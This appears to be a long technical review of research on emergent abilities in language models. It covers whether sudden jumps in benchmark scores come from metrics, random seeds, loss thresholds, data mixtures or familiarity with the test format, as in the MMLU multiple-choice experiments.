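A continuous metric can also improve for reasons that have little to do with the task. Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.001 after "Answer:", and a larger one has learned that a letter belongs there and gives each 0.25. The loss on the correct letter falls from 6.9 to 1.4, even though neither model favors the correct letter over the others. The Brier score has a similar weakness. A model that picks one of two options at random with 90% confidence gets an average Brier score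 of 0.82 (lower is better), and one that picks at random with 60% confidence gets 0.52. Wei and colleagues reported that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities, so part of the smooth improvement under the Brier score could come from reduced overconfidence.

The probabilities models assign to individual answer options suggest that something relevant to the task does change near the jump. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together among the smaller models and separated at about the model size where accuracy rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) describes the same pattern during training. On six tasks with sudden improvement, the gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen in models with 30 and 175 billion parameters just as accuracy began to rise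 sharply. Before that point, the models were getting better at predicting the text of the options but not much better at choosing between them.

### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

Before 2023, Wei and colleagues had already examined whether scoring might explain why LaMDA's results jumped on six BIG-bench tasks. On all six, the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew to about 27 billion parameters, while the ordinary scores stayed close to chance. They accepted that the models had made progress that the scores did not show, but they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would jump.

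They also re-scored three tasks that require written answers, using metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with a reference answer, and BLEURT, which rates similarity of meaning. The jump appeared with every metric. Schaeffer and colleagues respond to this apparent counterexample by pointing out that partial credit is not always gradual. BLEU multiplies its match scores for runs of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word run scores zero, even if it is a perfect three-word answer. In their simulations, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE dropped sharply when the chance of an error on each token rose from 5% to 10%.

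This objection does not apply to loss, which makes one of Wei's examples in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* more persuasive. On a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss had a large kink at the point where the score jumped. However, the kink may have another cause. According to the training figures in the 2022 paper, the LaMDA models between 1 and 29 billion parameters all trained on roughly 130 to 140 billion tokens. The next largest model, with 69 billion parameters, trained on 292 billion tokens, and the largest trained on 674 billion. The amount of training text therefore began to increase just above the model size at which the loss started to improve faster.

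Berti and colleagues list four tasks on which scores still jumped when answers received partial credit: modified arithmetic, naming chemical elements, French–English translation and the phonetic task. The chemistry example is doubtful, because they also report in the same survey that its jump disappeared under smoother metrics, and Wei and colleagues classed the task as smoothly improving.

Token edit distance has also drawn criticism as a metric for arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. If the correct answer is 2000, however, 1999 is off by one but has four wrong digits. A model could also earn credit for getting the length and the first digit right without being able to add. The metric is a reasonable measure of how many of the model's predictions are correct, which is all the formula requires,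 but a smooth curve on it is weak evidence that the ability to add improves gradually. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more broadly that the dispute is partly about what a metric means for mastery of the task, which the metric's mathematical form cannot settle.

### Is a jump in usable performance real?

In reply to the mirage argument, Wei said that for many tasks people want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to keep reporting accuracy, but it does not rebut the narrower claim that a jump in accuracy is no evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

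Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares sudden gains in ability to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty over a short period. The gradual improvement explains the sudden success, but the success is still real. Barak expects this to matter most in long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin everything after it. A task of 100 steps succeeds 5% of the time if each step is 97% reliable, 37% of the time at 99%, and 90% of the time at 99.9%. The abrupt curve for success on the whole task is the relevant one for anyone who relies on the result or worries that a model might complete a harmful task.

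Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on human preferences, and they knew of no research on whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds. A rough translation may be useful to a traveller but not to a court, so the same outputs could become useful gradually for one user and suddenly for another.

The mirage argument matters more for the other part of the definition of emergence, that nobody could have predicted the ability from smaller models. If testers can measure *p* in small models and extend its curve, they can raise the result to the power *L* to forecast accuracy before the jump. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it allowed such forecasts, but had seen no substantial evidence that one did. He contrasted emergent abilities with GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, which was predictable from models trained with about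 a thousandth of the computation. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

Addition is an easy case because everyone knows the correct digits and how many there are. Barak notes that for many real tasks, nobody may know how to divide the work into simpler parts with predictable success rates until a model has done it. It is therefore much easier to find a smooth metric after a jump than before it.

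The underlying quantity may not always change smoothly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained new models and still found a threshold on MMLU when they used the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. When researchers remove layers from a trained model, the reverse of the earlier pattern appears: the loss rises smoothly while the exam score drops abruptly.

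## Repeating training with other seeds, checkpoints and data

Comparing finished models doesn't show what caused a jump in ability, because the models usually differ in size, training text and random seed all at once. Researchers who train the models themselves can keep most of these fixed and change one at a time. They can also compare checkpoints from a single run, which are all the same size.

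### Scores plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, gave each one twelve tests, and plotted the scores against loss on the training text. When a small model late in training had the same loss as a large one early in training, the two scored about the same.

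On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. The team also trained 28 models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed close to chance on the same four tests.

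Du and colleagues re-scored the two exams with continuous metrics to see whether the scoring rule had produced the flat stretch. The probability of the correct option began to improve at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before that point, but a model can improve it just by becoming less overconfident. An uninformed model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, and the checkpoints did better than that only after the loss fell below the threshold.

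Du and colleagues think the same thing happened when Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. They estimate that only the largest model beat uninformed guessing on the four tasks, assuming the published scores had been divided by the number of options.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all-or-nothing scoring alone explains why MMLU accuracy starts out flat. It is weaker evidence of a sudden leap, because accuracy rose gradually once it was above chance. Loss also falls more and more slowly as training goes on, so a narrow range of loss on the graph can cover hundreds of billions of training tokens.

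A threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. If every model trains on the same amount of text, the loss of a model with *N* parameters is roughly

loss = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α

where *L*∞ is the loss that would remain at any size, and *N*₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability needs a loss below η, only models with more than *N*₀(η − *L*∞)^(−1/α) parameters will have it. Du and colleagues therefore propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This differs from the usual definition, because a small model can qualify if it trains for long enough.

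The 2.2 figure applies only to Du and colleagues' text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so other developers cannot use it as a target. The experiment also doesn't explain why the threshold exists. Du and colleagues suspect the cause is MMLU's difficulty, because scores on RACE, a reading exam with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start. RACE supplies a passage containing the information, while MMLU requires the model to know it already.

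### The order in which skills appear

Checkpoints can also show whether different models learn things in the same order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how ten open models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, performed on 91 small tasks during training. Some tasks were simple, such as copying a string or turning "run" into "running", and others combined steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The team recorded when each model first got 80% of the answers to each task exactly right.

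The order was similar even between models from different developers with different training text. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, then changes of word form, then translation. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81, and the lowest of the 45 was 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. In another 19 it appeared before one of the parts, and in three it appeared before both.

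The agreement depends on using a fixed pass mark. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They point out that a weak model can meet this relative standard without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose best score is 10% reaches half of that at 5%. The fixed pass mark can also mislead, because tasks that a model never learned tie for last place, so two models that fail at the same tasks will appear to agree regardless of what happened during training.

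These results don't settle whether the skills appeared abruptly. The team scored exact matches at about 20 checkpoints per model, and skills that improve smoothly at different rates would also cross a pass mark in a regular order. The finding is more useful for prediction, since a developer could use the order in one model family to guess what another will learn next.

Liu and colleagues also reconstructed the learning curves of combined tasks they had set aside, using tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. The estimates accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But the method doesn't forecast new abilities, because it needs the other tasks' scores from the same point in training and measures activity on prompts the model already answers correctly.

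### Sudden changes inside a smooth average

The average loss can fall smoothly even if one skill changes abruptly, because any one skill affects little of the text. It would also look smooth if a model learned a thousand skills, each in a small, abrupt step at a different time. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) summarises a similar theory of scaling, in which models learn discrete skills in order of how often the training data requires them.

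Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such steps by dividing up the loss. They first separated it by example, so that each predicted token had its own curve. One token may depend on several skills, however, so they also divided each curve according to how the weights moved. A direction here is a fixed pattern of change across all the weights. Between two checkpoints,

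change in loss on an example ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss along the direction × distance the weights moved along it)

The researchers added a correction for curvature, then grouped the tokens whose loss along a given direction fell at similar times.

They tried this on a 9-million-parameter network that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases where the network had to carry a one, which made up at most 51% of any group. When they split the loss by direction, carries made up 97% of one group. About 36% of these groups also showed a sudden change that began after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups from ordinary loss curves did. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, many groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first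 clause of a sentence.

The 97% comes from the purest group the researchers found, and it may be so high partly because dividing the loss along dozens of directions gave them many groups to choose from. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because one of the first two directions already gave a group with 90% carries. The method requires very frequent checkpoints and heavy computation, and nobody knows whether it would give equally clear results in a large model. But a pass mark can't have created these sudden changes, because Kangaslahti and colleagues measured them in the loss itself.

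### Hundreds of runs at each size

Du's curves for the three main models come from one run per size. A run depends partly on its seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. To test how much the seed matters, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition with 200 seeds per size and on counting with 250. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained the counting models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60.

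At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that did well on the longer problems and one that failed. On addition, the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly grew gradually with size, as did the average score, but the most common score stayed low and then jumped.

Suppose, for example, that a failed run scores 5%, a successful run scores 85%, and the chance of success rises steadily across three model sizes.

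| Model | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 21% | 5% |
| Medium | 45% | 41% | 5% |
| Large | 70% | 61% | 85% |

The average rises by 20 points each time, while the most common score doesn't change at first and then rises by 80. A developer who trains one model of each size sees only three draws, not either column. The chance that the small and middle models fail and the large one succeeds is 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.7, or 31%. The chance that only the small model fails is 25%. More than half of such developers would therefore see one clean jump, but not all at the same size. About a quarter would see a score fall as the models grew.

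When Zhao and colleagues connected the results of counting models of different sizes that shared a seed number, some lines jumped and others rose steadily. But a larger model needs more starting weights, so sharing a seed number doesn't make models of different sizes comparable, and each line connects unrelated random draws.

A model needs a minimum capacity to succeed at all, so chance is only part of the explanation. On addition, highly successful runs appeared abruptly when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. On counting, one-layer models of every width failed on sequences longer than those they had trained on, although they were almost perfect on the trained lengths. Success can therefore become possible at a much smaller size than the size at which it becomes likely. If each run has a 20% chance of success, ten runs will include at least one success 89%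 of the time, so training small models repeatedly could give early warning of an ability, provided they have the minimum capacity for it.

Changes in the chance that a run succeeds can also make larger models look worse. As the counting models became wider, their average score fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, and then recovered. The average among successful runs kept rising.

### Are the clusters produced by the metric?

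Exact-match scoring could in principle create two clusters out of a smooth spread of results. To check, Zhao and colleagues found the largest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over all the answers:

error = average over answers of (largest loss on any token)

This measure has no pass mark and is more sensitive than the average loss per token, which barely changes if a model gets one digit out of 40 wrong. The addition runs still formed two clusters.

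A grammar experiment gave a similar result for a different reason. The researchers trained 80 small models per setting to turn statements into questions. The practice questions fitted two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb (the correct rule) or moving the first auxiliary verb, and only the test distinguished between them. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" When 90% of the supporting sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The models that scored 0% had enough capacity to follow a rule consistently but had learned the wrong one, so their failure is not a lack of ability in the usual sense.

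### Eighty attempts to relearn MMLU

Training a useful language model from scratch 80 times would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a finished model with half a billion parameters. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output head, which turns the final state into scores for the next token. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

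| MMLU share of the training data | Scores of the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

At a share of 10%, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently scored around 25% or above. It formed two clusters only when the share was smaller.

A score near 0% on a four-option exam is worse than guessing and means the model did not give valid answers, so the models in the lower cluster had not relearned the format. The original MMLU rule compares only the four letters. Under that rule, a model that never ranked a letter first would still score about 25%, and much of the gap between the clusters could disappear.

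The clusters remained under a continuous metric. For the 10% mixture, the researchers applied Hartigan's dip test to the loss on the answers. The test finds the single-peaked distribution that best fits the results and measures the largest gap between the two. If the true distribution had one peak, a gap as large as the one they found would occur less than once in a thousand times. The test doesn't count the peaks, but the graph shows separate clusters. The loss on the general training mixture had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so the low-scoring models had not simply trained badly overall. In some mixtures, weak models with similar accuracy also formed separate clusters when measured by their loss on the answers.

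This is good evidence that a continuous metric does not always turn a jump into a smooth curve, but it does not show that models gain knowledge in jumps. The loss on the correct letter depends heavily on the probability the model gives to any letter at that position, so both metrics may reflect the same change in format.

The shortcut further limits the result because all 80 models began with the same trained lower layers, which had already learned from Qwen's original training text. The experiment measures how often a short period of training gives a network that starts with these layers the ability to answer the exam questions. It is only weak evidence of how often training from scratch would produce that ability. The practice data also contained far more exam questions than ordinary web text does.

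### Full retraining

Experiments that repeat the whole of training have found less variation so far. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, training each model on 300 billion tokens. Accuracy and the timing of the main phases of training were highly consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both 410-million-parameter models whose loss spiked suddenly. But on two science exams, agreement between seeds on individual questions settled about halfway between chance and perfect, so models with similar scores often got different questions right.

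These runs don't contradict the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, because they mostly cover a different situation. On the harder tests, every model performed at chance, so no cluster of successful runs could appear. On the easier tests, models of every size had learned something. Van der Wal and colleagues also counted a run as an outlier only if its score was more than two standard deviations from the average, a rule that would miss an even split. If five runs scored 0% and five scored 100%, each would be only about one standard deviation from the average. However, the consistent accuracy curves make such a split unlikely on the tests where models beat chance.

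*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) extends full retraining to models with 7 billion parameters and measures how much scores vary between seeds under both standard and more continuous metrics. Van der Wal and colleagues describe the set as ten models trained on 210 billion tokens each. Ten results are too few to show the shape of a distribution clearly. The runs may also have stopped too early to show how seeds affect when MMLU scores rise above chance, since OLMo-7B-0424, a model of about the same size, needed about 400 billion tokens to reach that point when it answered by letter.

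### Changing the mix of data

A sharp threshold can also come from competition between kinds of training text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented biographies for 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters from scratch on 32 billion tokens. At each mixture they tried, the smaller models learned almost none of the biographical details, but above a certain model size, accuracy rose quickly to over 60%. That size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the mixture.

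The share of biographies in the training text also had a threshold. Models with 70 million parameters scored near zero at shares of 10% to 25% and began to improve steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, models with 410 million parameters scored near zero at shares up to 30% and about 80% at a share of 40%. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model trained on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times, still memorized almost none of them.

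Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model as having a limited amount of storage, which training uses wherever it lowers the loss most. Let *r* be the share of biographies, *p* the frequency of each fact within them, and *M* the model's capacity in bits. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with capacity as *A* × *M*^(−α), plus a constant. Then

gain from one more bit of biography = *rp*

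gain from one more bit of web text = (1 − *r*) × α*A* × *M*^(−α−1)

In a small model, web text gives the larger gain, so the biographies get no storage. The gain from web text shrinks as the model grows, and the two are equal when

*M* = [(1 − *r*)α*A* / (*rp*)]^(1/(1+α))

Because every fact is equally frequent, the biographies all become worth storing at this capacity, and the score jumps.

The theory also predicts that the threshold, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact, falls in proportion to *M*^(−(1+α)). The team estimated the exponent 1 + α at 1.283 from the loss on web text, and at 1.152 by measuring the threshold directly with biographies of different frequencies. The two values are fairly close, which means that an ability can appear abruptly and still follow a predictable rule, even if the small models' scores alone would not reveal it.

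Another prediction is that discarding some biographies will improve accuracy, because the rest then appear more often. In one experiment with a 410-million-parameter model, keeping 56.25% of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero.

Gu and colleagues found the same sharp changes in loss as in accuracy, so the thresholds are not caused by accuracy requiring an exact match. They also saw similar thresholds in a task other than memorising facts, when models learned to calculate the slope of a line between two points.

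Real text is much less uniform than the biographies. Some facts appear on thousands of pages and others on one, so models should start to learn them at different sizes. Scores on a broad exam would then rise gradually with model size even if each fact had a sharp threshold. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in three families of open models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2. They used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency, and larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects. The minimum popularity a subject needed fell roughly as a power of model size.

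## Teaching every model the test format first

In the experiment with invented biographies, the researchers controlled all of each model's training data. Researchers comparing published models don't have this control, and some of those models were trained on far more exam questions than others. A sudden rise in MMLU scores could therefore mean that larger models have more knowledge, or that they have learned to match their knowledge to a multiple-choice letter. One way to tell which is to train every model on the same practice questions before testing it.

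Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test during training. This differs from training on leaked test questions, because a model can practise multiple choice without seeing a question from MMLU. Some developers add question-and-answer data to the ordinary training text. Others choose the mixture of text that gives the best exam results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct version of this, in which a classifier scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and the developers keep only the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

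### Fifty-six models before and after practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, meaning models without a final round of fine-tuning, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention exam-like training data at about that time. To compare older and newer models at equal computation, they fitted this equation to the scores:

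*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r* + ε

Here *A* is accuracy, *r* is the chance level (0.25 on MMLU) and *C* is the number of training operations. The point of emergence, *c*ₑ, is the value of log *C* at which scores begin to rise. Below it, the first term is zero and the equation predicts chance for an older model, while above it accuracy rises by α for each unit of log *C*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage, and ε is random noise. Suppose the logarithm is to base 10, α is 0.15 and *c*ₑ is 22. An older model trained with 10²³ operations should then score 40%, and if θ is 0.07, a newer one should score 47%.

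The actual estimates of θ were 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The equation is simplified, with the same point of emergence for all models and the same advantage for newer models at every size. If the only difference were that newer models' scores started rising at a smaller size, θ would be an average over sizes with a large gap and sizes with none.

The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on both tests and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, often rising from chance by ten points or more. Before fine-tuning, every model in the Pythia family had scored at chance, which made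 it look as if size made no difference in that family. After fine-tuning, Pythia followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

The researchers also produced the gap on purpose by fine-tuning copies of older models. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and the lead vanished after both groups had further practice. Dividing the models by language instead of date gave a similar result. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU, and practice removed that gap too. A model's date is therefore probably a rough stand-in for how much practice it has had.

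Some models had already practiced more than others, so giving them all the same additional practice makes them comparable only if more practice eventually stops helping. The small remaining gap suggests that practice had mostly stopped helping, but the estimate is imprecise for mathematics. In a separate causal analysis, the team estimated that newer models had no remaining advantage on GSM8K, but the standard error was 3.2 points, so a true advantage of several points is still possible. On MMLU the standard error was 0.9 points. The result of a single fine-tuning run can also depend on the random seed, as Zhao and colleagues found with MMLU-style practice.

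### How far practice moves the threshold

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models repeatedly during fine-tuning, refitting the equation each time, to see how practice affects the point of emergence.

| Practice examples | MMLU: operations at the point of emergence | GSM8K: operations at the point of emergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | – |
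| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| 320,000 | – | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

On MMLU, the threshold fell about 23-fold, from roughly the computation of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to that of the 410-million-parameter one. A straight line also fitted the scores increasingly well, accounting for 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after 64,000 examples.

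Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe this as emergence gradually disappearing. The threshold may instead have moved to a size where there are hardly any models to test. Only two of the older models, the Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, used less computation than the final MMLU threshold. With so few points on the flat part, a straight line would fit well even if the flat part were still there.

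Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, could examine the flat part of the curve more closely because they plotted scores against loss for many checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning lowered the threshold but did not remove it. Scores still stayed near a constant floor before rising, but the rise began at a higher loss, which means in weaker models, and more fine-tuning moved it to a higher loss still.

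The movement was regular enough to support forecasts. Snell and colleagues fitted

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*a* + *c*

where *E* is the loss at which scores start to rise, *D* is the number of practice examples, and *k*, *a* and *c* come from the data. They then reduced *D* to the handful of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. Using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which had scored at or close to the floor without practice, they predicted the loss at which scores would rise to within 0.1 on all four tests they tried. The forecasts reached models with about four times as much computation on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice as much on the other two tests. This is a direct challenge to the unpredictability in the definition of emergence, at least over short distances. The small models' ordinary scores contained almost no warning of the rise, but their response to practice did.

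### The same questions with and without letters

Practice could have closed the gap between older and newer models by teaching the older ones something new. To avoid that problem, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran another experiment in which they changed the questions instead of the models. They used ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a common-sense test with four answer options per question. Testers usually run both in the cloze format, where the prompt doesn't list the answer options.

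In that format, the gaps between newer and older models were 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag, neither statistically significant. When the team rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice set reduced those gaps to 1.4 and 0.9 points. Removing the lettered options from MMLU shrank its gap from about 7 points to under 1.

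Leaked test questions would probably help a model in either format, so the team concludes that newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice. Cloze scores could underestimate strong models and hide a real difference in knowledge, but even if they halved every difference, a 7-point gap on MMLU would still show up as 3 or 4 points.

Whether the improvement with scale looked sudden on these tests also depended more on the question format than on the metric. In the cloze format, accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag rose smoothly as computation increased, even though accuracy is an all-or-nothing metric. When the same models had to answer with a letter, they stayed near chance and then improved sharply between about 10²² and 10²³ operations. The improvement was still sharp, on MMLU as well, when the team replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which is continuous.

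Models can also learn the letter format without deliberate practice if they are trained on enough text. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compares small models before and after instruction tuning. Models with relatively little training improved considerably on lettered MMLU questions, while those trained on more than 10 trillion tokens improved little or not at all, apparently because they had already learned the format.

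### When each format becomes usable

Comparing finished models cannot show when a model learned a fact and when it learned to use that fact in an exam. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 simple facts through 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. The facts were of five kinds, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments musicians play. The paper tested each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format.

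They counted a fact as available in a format when the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6, and a format as learned when at least a quarter of the facts were available in it.

| Format | What the model has to do | Training steps before it was learned |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Continue "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 |
| Fill in the blank | Supply the missing word | 70,000 |
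| Open question | Answer without options | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | Choose the right answer from four | 99,000 |
| Negative multiple choice | Choose the wrong answer from two | 868,000 |
| Verification | Judge a statement true or false | Final stage, on long texts |

The researchers had a checkpoint about every 14,000 steps, so multiple choice came only two checkpoints after completion, a short delay in a stage of roughly 1.4 million steps. The delay for the last two formats was much longer. The model needed almost nine times as many steps to reliably pick the wrong capital from two options as it did to pick the right one from four. Testing it only with true-or-false questions would have made it seem to learn these facts near the end of training, long after it could state many of them.

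Individual facts often did not transfer between formats either. If a model could already retrieve a fact in one format and had learned another, Elhelo and colleagues expected it to retrieve the fact in both. It failed to do so in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test. The failure rate was 50.3% for a model with 32 billion parameters. Some of these failures may come from the low threshold for counting a format as learned, since a model that handles a quarter of the facts in a format may still be learning it.

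Facts were available on time in 72.3% of cases for multiple choice but only 31.9% for completion. Recognising an answer probably takes less knowledge than producing it, so a multiple-choice score can overstate what a model knows as well as understate it.

### Does practice reveal an ability or teach it?

A model that scores at chance before practice and 40% afterwards may have had the ability all along or acquired it during practice. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes the first case as making behaviour the model can already reach more likely, and the second as adding to the behaviour it can reach. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples can do either.

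The content of the practice data gives some indication of whether practice revealed abilities the models already had or taught them new ones. Wang and Heckel (2026) report in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the MMLU practice set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions. It is unlikely to contain enough law, medicine and physics to explain the gains across MMLU's 57 subjects. The 600,000 mathematics practice examples, however, could well teach a model to solve problems like those in GSM8K. The case that practice revealed existing abilities is therefore much stronger for MMLU. Snell and colleagues' MMLU result is harder to interpret, because they fine-tuned models on the exam's test questions and scored them on its separate validation questions, which cover the same subjects.

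The amount of practice is another indication, since revealing an ability should take less data than teaching it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. They record the model's loss on each practice answer just before training on it, and then calculate

excess = sum of the recorded losses − *n* × (final loss on new questions)

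where *n* is the number of practice questions. The excess estimates how much the model absorbed that also helps with new questions. Suppose that two models start with a loss of 1.39, the value for guessing among four letters, and finish at 0.60. If the first makes the whole improvement after 20 questions, its excess is 20 × 0.79, or about 23 bits. If the second improves steadily over 10,000 questions, its excess is about 5,700 bits. Their scores before and after would look the same.

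A small excess doesn't prove that the ability was already there. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can sometimes rule out many possible rules, so a model might also learn a simple rule with only a small excess. On the other hand, the MMLU threshold was still falling between 16,000 and 64,000 practice questions, which is a lot of practice for learning to reply with a letter. Small models may be slow to learn the format, or they may also have been learning to compare options or read questions more carefully.

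Snell and colleagues found that a very simple change to the weights could move the MMLU threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did. They used LoRA, which in its most restricted form builds the change to each weight matrix from one column and one row of numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means adjusting about 8,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Leaving out the solved examples in the prompt had no meaningful effect on the threshold, and neither did training a short prefix while keeping the weights fixed. The restricted LoRA update seems unlikely to have stored facts from dozens of subjects, but it could have taught a general procedure for choosing among options.

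A stricter test would give models practice in some subjects and test them on others, such as practice in history followed by a test in chemistry. A useful control would be practice on questions that every model can already answer, such as finding the only animal in a list of four words. If that moved the threshold as far as practice on real exam questions did, the models must have been missing only the skill of matching an answer to its letter. Practice with randomly shuffled answers would be a poor substitute, because it could teach a model to produce a letter but would also teach it that the correct letter doesn't depend on the question.

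Wang and Heckel came close to this kind of control by training models on the benchmark's questions without the answers. They first gave each model one question with its answer, then rewarded any response that matched the model's own most common answer. In published scores from before this training, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model in mathematics. After every model had been trained this way, the gap almost disappeared. The models scored about as well on held-back questions as on the ones used in training, so they had not simply adapted to particular questions.

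This method can improve more than format. If a model gives the right answer in four attempts out of ten and a different wrong answer in each of the others, rewarding its most common answer will make it give the right one nearly every time. This still counts as revealing an existing ability, because the model could already reach that answer. One group, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, kept its lead. These models had learned from the output of a stronger model, and the researchers take the result as a sign that such training can add real ability. The results provide little evidence about thresholds in size, because the fine-tuned versions were the same size as the base model.

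Wang and Heckel also found that the effect of ordinary fine-tuning as preparation for a mathematics test depends on the source of the training examples. They fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a set of 500 problems varied by more than 16 points across the sources.

### What scale still explains

After fine-tuning, MMLU scores still rose steadily with computation, so practice had not made small models as good as large ones. The equation accounted for 98.9% of the variation among the 56 models. Fine-tuning did reduce the difference between models with equal computation.

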